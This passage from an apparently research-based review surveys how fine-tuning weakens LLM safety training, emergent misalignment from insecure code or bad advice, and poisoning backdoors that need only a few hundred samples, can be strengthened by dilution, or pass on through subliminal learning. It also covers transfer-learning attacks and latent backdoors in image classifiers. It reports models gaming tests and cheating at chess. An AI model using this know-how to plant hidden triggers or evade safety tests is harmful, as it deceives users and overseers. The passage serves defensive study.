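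*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used this idea to pick out risky examples from Alpaca and Dolly. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 13.0% of harmful requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 66.5% after training on 100 that the gradient method selected. On Dolly, the figures were 8.2% and 53.3%. A similar method that compared the model's internal activity instead of gradients reached 71.0% on Alpaca, more than the 65.8% reached by training on 100 openly harmful examples.

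Similarity to harmful data was, by itself, a poor predictor of which examples would damage safety. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by that similarity, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones (53.1% against 46.6%). On Dolly, they did about ten times as much. The ranking became useful only when it also accounted for how closely each example resembled a safe response. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Benign Samples Matter!* that the dangerous examples are instead outliers, which lie far from the safety-trained model's typical data and can push its weights out of the safe range.

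Wang and colleagues tracked a model's weights throughout training. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on safe preferences, to find a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction in weight space. During harmless fine-tuning, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. The researchers then scored each example by how much more its update pointed in the danger direction than in the safety direction.

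To test the scores, they divided each dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples and trained a separate model on each group. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the harmful-response rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the group ranked riskiest to the one ranked safest. The rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 settings. The gradient method of He and colleagues predicted the order correctly in one of six settings, and for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the group it ranked riskiest did the least damage. Individual examples differ greatly in risk, but earlier methods often failed to identify the dangerous ones.

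Two other groups of researchers give reasons to doubt that training only on low-conflict examples would leave safety intact, as it would if conflict were the full explanation.

### Curvature

The formula for conflicting examples describes one small training step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a training run can start out harmless and then shift towards changing the weights that matter for safety.

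They begin with a puzzle. Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space, and a random change to a very large model would hardly touch them. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion mattered, only about one part in 8 million of a random update's squared length would fall along them. Yet harmless fine-tuning often damages safety. The theory explains this with three conditions:

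- **Concentrated sensitivity.** Safety depends strongly on a few directions and very little on the rest.
- **A harmless start.** The first fine-tuning updates have almost no component along the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns, and it turns partly towards the sensitive directions.

Let $\theta^*$ be the starting weights, $g$ the gradient there and $t$ the training time. Early in training, the weights move by approximately

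$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term is the initial push, and the second is the bend. Because of the harmless start, the first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. The second contributes a distance of at least $\gamma t^2/2$, where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the coupling. The starting point is a minimum of the safety loss, so the loss grows with the square of this distance, like height near the bottom of a bowl:

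$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by $2^4 = 16$. The loss is the average fall in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to safe answers. Suppose it is 0.01 after 100 steps. A typical safe answer would then be about 1% less likely, and a developer who tested the model would see almost nothing wrong. After 200 steps the loss would be 0.16, and the answer would be 15% less likely. If the law still held after 400 steps, the loss would be 2.56, and the answer would be 92% less likely.

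The result assumes an idealised setting in which the starting model already behaves exactly as its developer wants, the loss changes smoothly, training follows the gradient continuously instead of in separate steps, and the weights stay close to where they began. An appendix relaxes the first assumption. The proof also allows for an error that grows with $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ at short training times. The fourth-power law follows only if that error is small, which the paper does not show.

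Springer and colleagues did not test the law itself in their experiments. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and calculated how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along them. With full fine-tuning, this overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it did not clearly flag the risky Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selected. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling because it required too much computation.

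Measurements of safety over the course of training give the theory mixed support. Wang and colleagues saw safety in Qwen3-8B decline slowly and then collapse, which looks like what the theory predicts. But the drift along their danger direction was fastest early on and had slowed by the time safety collapsed, whereas the theory predicts accelerating drift. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier loss. In the runs that weakened refusals, the harmful-response rate had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points after only 25 of 200 steps. A fourth-power curve would have reached 1/4,096 of its final height by then. This suggests that the fourth-power law cannot describe an entire run of this kind, but it does not disprove the theorem, which covers only the start of training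 and concerns a different quantity from the response rate.

### Broken routing

According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and safety training adds a connection from that representation to a refusal. Fine-tuning damages the connection, so the model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it.

The paper presents this as an alternative to conflicting examples. It reports that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all damage safety to a comparable degree, but its detailed results are less even. The table shows the harmful-response rates of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The researchers chose the low-conflict examples with the two earlier selection methods.

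| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, method of He and colleagues | Low conflict, method of Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses. But a rate above 50% still means that safety has collapsed, so avoiding the examples these methods flag is not enough to preserve it.

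Even this conclusion depends on how well the two methods measure conflict, and Wang and colleagues found that both often ranked examples badly. When they trained the same model on the Alpaca examples that their own method scored as safest, its harmful-response rate was only 0.4%. This result is not directly comparable with that of the routing experiment, which used full fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA and a different safety test. Nobody has yet shown whether a better ranking would also protect a model during full fine-tuning.

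Several experiments in the routing paper support its positive claim, with varying strength. When the researchers measured the model's leaning towards refusal or compliance at each layer, the refusal signal still grew after fine-tuning, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's activity almost directly determines the next word, so the copy would have carried over most of the behaviour whatever had caused the change.

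Refusals were also easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. In one version of the model, starting the answer with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The paper takes this as a sign that the safety-related representations survived. But Qi and colleagues had found that starting with a refusal phrase also reduces harmful responses in base models that never had safety training, so the apology's effect cannot show that anything from safety training remained.

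Cao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in eight chat models. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. It still worked, which it would not have done if fine-tuning had erased the distinction.

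In every model, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time at the last token of the request, even in a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, immediately before the answer. At that point, the models that had become less likely to refuse kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while the others kept 87%. The more a model's harmful-response rate had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

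This is strong evidence against the idea that harmless fine-tuning makes a model forget what is harmful. The evidence for a broken connection is weaker. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals. The probe was also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. On those requests, models that had lost refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. The study did not cover reinforcement fine-tuning, and its claims about behaviour do not apply to models that reason before answering.

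### What the explanations imply for defences

Shallow safety training and broken routing largely describe the same event, the first in terms of the opening words of the answer and the second in terms of the internal activity that produces them. Conflicting examples and curvature are also compatible, as the first and second terms of the same approximation. If the data push towards the sensitive directions from the start, the distance grows in proportion to training time and the loss grows with the square of that time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 4 instead of 16. Forgetting is compatible with all of these explanations if it means only that nothing in the objective protects refusals.

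The explanations differ mainly on whether careful data selection could be enough to preserve safety training. The conflict explanation suggests that it could, while the curvature and routing explanations imply that ordinary training can weaken safety even without especially risky examples. Each explanation also predicts which defences will work.

| Explanation | Defence that should help | When it should fail |
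|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Keep safety examples, or the original model's predictions, in the training | The customer's data directly contradict them |
| Shallow safety training | Limit changes to the first words, or teach the model to refuse later in an answer | For limits on the first words: an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful later |
| Conflicting examples | Score the data and remove the riskiest examples | The remaining examples still cause damage |
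| Curvature | Keep updating which weight changes are off limits as training proceeds | The provider sets the limits once, at the start |
| Broken routing | Repair refusals with a few safety examples after fine-tuning | Training has also damaged the model's representation of harm |

Protecting one internal marker of refusal may not be enough to preserve safety training during fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on example refusals reduced harmful answers more than matching the original model's predictions did, even though it moved the model's main "refusal direction" further from its original position. In Llama, refusals largely survived when the researchers removed that direction.

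LoRA also protects less well when training is longer. In the routing experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-response rate with LoRA was 2.4% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning, but 44.8% after 5,000 examples. A defence that works in a short test can therefore fail in a fine-tuning job of ordinary size.

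## Training data that plants hidden or wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning data can add harmful behaviour to a model as well as remove its refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, which was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

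### Emergent misalignment

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with this problem can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a low harmful-response rate does not rule the problem out. Researchers instead ask the model open-ended questions, for example about power or money, and have another model judge whether the answers are misaligned.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to look for the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same programming requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same flawed code, but users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference, since a request for teaching material gives the assistant a harmless reason to write flawed code.

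Later work found that models trained on the teaching control can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so with the ordinary wording. The result depends on the model, as GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

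Mixing bad data with good data can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers with no system prompt and with one requesting a code-like format.

| Share of insecure code | Model | No system prompt | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
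| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested these models with the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong. The misbehaviour appeared when a prompt resembled the bad training data, even though nobody had planted a trigger.

### OpenAI's account of persona features

Incorrect advice can have the same effect as bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a person checking the data is less likely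 to notice them.

The OpenAI team saw the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain it. Reinforcement fine-tuning also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, this result suggests that training drew on something already in the model.

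To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see which caused misbehaviour.

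Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the most powerful responded to text in which morally questionable characters speak, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

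Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. A malicious or careless character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it lowers the training error on a dataset of bad advice. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. This account is incomplete, since strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, and none of the ten features alone reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

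Later studies mostly support the idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features back to web documents and found stories about villains and domination. Earlier work had usually identified the persona in models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this weakness by identifying the persona beforehand and comparing its effect with that of random directions of the same size.

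*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving the differences between its characters, to test whether the assistant still becomes harmful. Until someone runs that test, both processes may contribute.

The amount of bad data needed is also uncertain. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although activity in the toxic persona feature had already risen at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers at 5% insecure code when the prompt resembled the training data, so the higher thresholds may partly reflect tests whose prompts lacked that resemblance. Most of these datasets were synthetic. With text written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment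 only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses its trigger in advance, whereas in emergent misalignment the prompts that set off the misbehaviour are a by-product of training.

A model with a backdoor has learned to misbehave when a trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data in which the assistant complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refused those that did not. One of the resulting models complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. It refused 93% when they contained a similar phrase instead, and all of them when they contained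 neither, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Ability tests would not have exposed it either, because the model scored lower than the original on three standard tests but higher than a model fine-tuned on the same number of clean examples.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of such attacks depends far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. Researchers had previously described the attacks by the share an attacker had to control. The team first trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

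The same pattern held in fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The team also used OpenAI's hosted service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

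For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a curve to the attack's success rate $S$, given $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned:

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Each additional poisoned example brings the exponent 14% closer to zero, which quickly offsets the effect of a larger dataset. On this curve, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the exact figure means little, but the weak dependence on dataset size matches the measurements.

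A buyer who has verified 99.9% of a 100,000-example dataset may therefore still have a problem, because 100 examples remain unchecked. But the number needed varies. In one series of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, and further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The behaviours were also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a similar number of examples could make an AI agent carry out complicated sabotage. They also note that researchers have seldom studied how easily an outsider could get examples into a company's fine-tuning data.

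Results from one model size do not always carry over to another. Earlier work had found that a backdoor spread almost perfectly from one language to others in larger models. When Li and colleagues tested it in models with 1 to 4 billion weights, it failed completely.

### Why diluting suspect data may not help

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding clean data will do little to weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned examples could not produce alone.

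Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B. They instructed one copy to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words, in reply to prompts that included a particular first name. Qwen trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that Qwen had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the chosen name, and never otherwise.

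Longer training cannot explain the result, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced at most 4.0%. The effect also appeared with other kinds of data and another model:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Model | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
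| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Adopts a 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads handwritten digits | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misaligned answers came from training on examples in which an assistant games the test it is supposed to pass. The dataset stayed at 970 examples, with clean examples replacing most of the poisoned ones. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so poisoned data alone had little effect. The model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time when a normal system prompt replaced the trigger.

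Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can link the German to either one. It favours the task, which is the larger part of the input. Ordinary conversations do not involve that task, so no German appears. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the model shows after the trigger is

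$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term to almost zero and raises $L$ to about 76%. Because the constants were chosen for illustration, the closeness of these results to the measured 0% and 72% is not independent evidence for the model. The model also does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

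A company that mixes a suspect purchased dataset with plenty of its own data for the same task, as a precaution, could make a backdoor stronger, because closely matched data strengthened the backdoors most. General instruction data alone did not bring out the German, but replacing half of the clean lists with it weakened the effect without removing it. Testing the suspect dataset by training a model on it alone could also miss a backdoor.

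Dilution does not always backfire. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model almost stopped an unwanted trait from spreading. Their own language-model experiments covered two small models, mostly with LoRA, and nobody has shown the effect in a large deployed model. Even so, someone who does not know what is wrong with a dataset cannot tell in advance whether adding clean data will weaken the problem, hide it or make it worse.

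### Subliminal learning

A model fine-tuned on lists of numbers can acquire a preference for German through an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write number sequences. After removing anything that was not a number, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the sequences, and the copy acquired the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's hosted service, and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

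Cloud and colleagues traced the effect to the models' shared starting weights. In a simplified version of the argument, the generating model has acquired its trait through a small weight change $\Delta_G$. This shifts its outputs on unrelated inputs by about $J\Delta_G$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. A copy that begins from the same starting weights and takes one small training step towards those outputs changes by $\Delta_C = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

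$$\langle \Delta_C, \Delta_G \rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_G \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The copy therefore never moves away from the change that produced the trait, and usually moves partly towards it, whatever the data are about. If the two models started with different weights, they would have different versions of $J$, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The argument covers only one small step and assumes that a weight change produced the trait, whereas many experiments give the generating model its trait through a system prompt.

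Experiments broadly confirm that a shared origin matters, though transfer can occur without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small research models with 160 million weights. Among the runs that beat every control, the probability of naming the chosen animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when both models were the same, but by 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent.

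The barrier is weaker for ordinary language, where other studies have found that traits can pass between model families. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes a setting in which separately trained models acquired a trait as readily as related models did, because similar training data had given them similar internal representations of words.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning, and often disappeared when the system prompt changed. In one case, a model named the chosen animal in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the original rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in their small models with full fine-tuning, so it does not occur only with LoRA.

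More complicated traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A second copy of the model, trained on number sequences from the first, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another test, a copy tried to cheat at chess in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%, after training on number sequences from a model that cheated. In both cases, however, the copy learned from the generating model's probabilities for each possible next token, which an ordinary text dataset does not contain.

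Subliminal learning is less practical than ordinary poisoning as an attack on someone else's fine-tuning, because the attacker usually needs a misbehaving model that shares the victim's starting model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) consider it a less likely threat to hosted services for a similar reason. The requirement is easier to meet when the victim uses an open-weight model, because the attacker can download the same one. Even without an attacker, developers may meet the requirement when they train a model on text from an earlier version of it, and could pass on a fault that no one would find by reading the data.

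## Weaknesses inherited from the starting model

A developer who builds on someone else's model can inherit its faults along with its abilities. Attackers plant some of these faults by tampering with the starting model before its release. Others exist without any tampering, because anyone who can download the starting model can study much of the product built on it.

### What the public model gives away

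Suppose a developer freezes the first $K$ layers copied from a starting model and trains the rest. Let $T_K(x)$ be the activity that an image $x$ produces at layer $K$, and let $g$ stand for all the later layers. The finished model computes

$$S(x) = g\left(T_K(x)\right)$$

The developer keeps the later layers, $g$, private, but the layers up to $K$, $T_K$, are public. If two images produce the same activity at layer $K$, $g$ receives the same input for both and must give both the same label, however the developer trained it. An attacker can look for such a pair on a downloaded copy of the starting model without sending anything to the product.

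The argument holds exactly when the copied layers are frozen. A weaker version also holds for LoRA and for full retraining, which usually leaves those layers close to the public original.

### Misclassification attacks on image classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues based an attack on this observation in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). They altered a picture slightly so that it produced activity at a chosen layer of the starting model similar to that produced by a picture from another class. Their attacker knows the starting model and which layers the developer froze, but not the product's weights or training data, and sends the product only the finished picture.

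They tested four classifiers, each built with the form of transfer learning that gave it the highest accuracy. The table shows how often the classifiers gave the altered pictures the attacker's chosen label, and how often they gave them any wrong label.

| Task | Frozen layers | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
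| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The researchers could not see the alterations. The attack got weaker as developers retrained more layers, even though the traffic-sign test allowed more distortion than the face test. The tasks and networks also differed, so the number of frozen layers may not fully explain why the attack weakened.

A conventional attack, which looks for pictures that the starting model mislabels, fooled the finished models less than 0.3% of the time. The finished models had new labels and a new final layer, so the starting model's mistakes did not carry over. The finished models did share the starting model's internal description of the picture.

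Many developers lack the data to retrain more layers, which seems the obvious remedy for inherited weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 pictures per person, retraining just the last layer still produced a model that was 97.69% accurate, but retraining two more layers as well produced one that was only 19.1% accurate.

Later attacks needed even less knowledge. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used only a classifier's feature extractor, the layers that describe an image before the final layer labels it, without any information about the labels. It reduced one image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise assumes the attacker has only the public starting model.

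Wang and colleagues tested a defence that deletes random pixels from each picture before it is classified, which disrupts the attacker's careful alterations. In face recognition, this reduced the success of attacks aimed at a chosen label from 92.6% to 30.3%, but accuracy fell from 98.55% to 91.4%. Iris recognition was too sensitive to noise for this defence, and deleting 2% of pixels cut its accuracy to 51.93%. An attacker who knows about the deletion can also allow for it when altering the picture.

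The better defence retrains every layer while penalising the model for producing activity too similar to the starting model's. The success rate on faces fell to 30.87%, with accuracy at 95.69%. On irises it fell from 100% to 12.6%, and accuracy rose slightly. Training took about two hours instead of minutes. Neither defence did much against an attacker who only needed the model to give any wrong label. Those attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on faces. Such an attack may be enough to make a security system reject a legitimate user, though not to impersonate a particular one.

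### Identifying the starting model

These attacks rely on the attacker knowing which starting model a product was built from. Developers often publish this, and Wang and colleagues showed that an outsider could sometimes identify the model with a few queries.

If a developer retrained only the last layer, the product's raw scores for a picture are

$$S(x) = W\,T(x) + b$$

where $T(x)$ is the activity just before that layer and $W$ and $b$ are the developer's private numbers. For each candidate starting model, the researchers made pictures that drove $T(x)$ close to zero. If the candidate was the right one, the picture almost disappeared from the calculation and only $b$ remained, which is nearly even across the labels. If it was wrong, the scores stayed as uneven as for any ordinary picture.

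The method measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete equality. Across seven products, each built from a different starting model, the coefficient was below 0.058 for every correct match and above 0.443 for every wrong one. The method also distinguished two releases of the same Google model. It failed on products whose developers had retrained more layers, but an attacker could infer from the failure that the product would be harder to fool.

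To see how common the exposure was, the researchers built classifiers by following the official tutorials for three popular machine-learning tools. They attacked only these classifiers, not any customer's product. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on the classifier built with Google's tutorial, 99.4% with Microsoft's and 88.0% with the one for Facebook's PyTorch. Microsoft's tutorial retrained all layers by default, so the 99.4% figure applies to an optional setting.

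Retraining all layers in PyTorch barely helped, and the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues think this is because the short, gentle training hardly changed the weights. Unfreezing layers therefore offers little protection unless training also changes their weights.

The 2018 method does not apply directly to today's chatbots because it relies on a retrained final layer and a short list of candidates. But language model developers often publicly name their starting model. When they do not, a malicious publisher can plant a distinctive response in the starting model and look for it in finished products, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*.

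### Latent backdoors

An attacker who publishes the starting model can build a weakness into it beforehand. The idea of hiding malicious behaviour in a neural network's weights predates large language models, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013. Transfer learning at first seemed to be an obstacle, because an ordinary backdoor links a trigger to one of the model's labels, and the developer replaces the layer that assigns those labels.

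*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor that links a trigger to activity inside the model instead of to a label, for a target class that does not exist in the starting model. Suppose an attacker wants to impersonate an employee of a company that will later install face recognition. The attacker alters a public model of celebrity faces so that any face carrying a small printed pattern produces the same activity as photographs of the employee, at a layer developers normally freeze. The published model has no label for the employee, so testing its labels does not reveal the backdoor.

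The company then adds the employee as a class and trains the final layers on clean photographs. Those layers learn to associate the employee's name with the activity that the employee's face produces. Because the pattern produces the same activity, the company's own training completes the backdoor, even though its data is clean.

The table gives the results on four tasks. The attacker had either one picture of the target or several (between 3 and 50). The last two columns compare normal accuracy when the developer started from the tampered model (in the several-picture case) and from a clean one.

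| Task | Success, several pictures | Success, one picture | Accuracy, tampered | Accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to that of a clean version. This is true of three tasks, but accuracy on face recognition was 5.6 percentage points lower. A developer with no clean version to compare might not notice the difference.

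The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the developer's. It succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of a stop sign. Against a system trained on images of eight volunteers' irises, it succeeded 90.8% of the time with irises cropped from web photographs. The researchers also planted backdoors for several politicians at once, as an attacker might do before an election if the winner will later be added to a face-recognition system. The success rate stayed near 100% for up to three targets and was still 60% for nine.

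Of the four defences they tried on the face model, three were impractical:

- **Reconstructing the trigger.** A leading detection method tries to work out the trigger from the model's labels. It cannot run on the starting model, which lacks the label, and on the finished model it produced a pattern unlike the real one.
- **Pruning.** Removing little-used units and retraining eventually weakened the backdoor, but normal accuracy fell below 11.5%.
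- **Blurring.** Getting the attack below 20% success meant blurring pictures so much that accuracy fell below 65%.
- **Retraining earlier layers.** The attack failed completely once the developer retrained any layer before the one that held the backdoor.

Retraining earlier layers worked because it changed the computation the attacker relied on. However, a developer with little data loses accuracy by training more layers. The developer also does not know which layer holds the backdoor, and the attacker writes the recommendations on which layers to freeze. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes a related attack that needed little knowledge of the developer's data. It attributes the problem to the complexity of modern models, which makes the problem hard to avoid.

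### Backdoors that survive later training

Retraining every layer removed the latent backdoor from the image classifiers, but backdoors in language models can survive it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig gave an early demonstration in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They altered a pre-trained language model so that, after a customer had fine-tuned it as a classifier, an attacker could control how it classified a text by inserting a chosen keyword. The attack worked for sentiment, toxicity and spam classification, even when the attacker knew little about the customer's data or training procedure.

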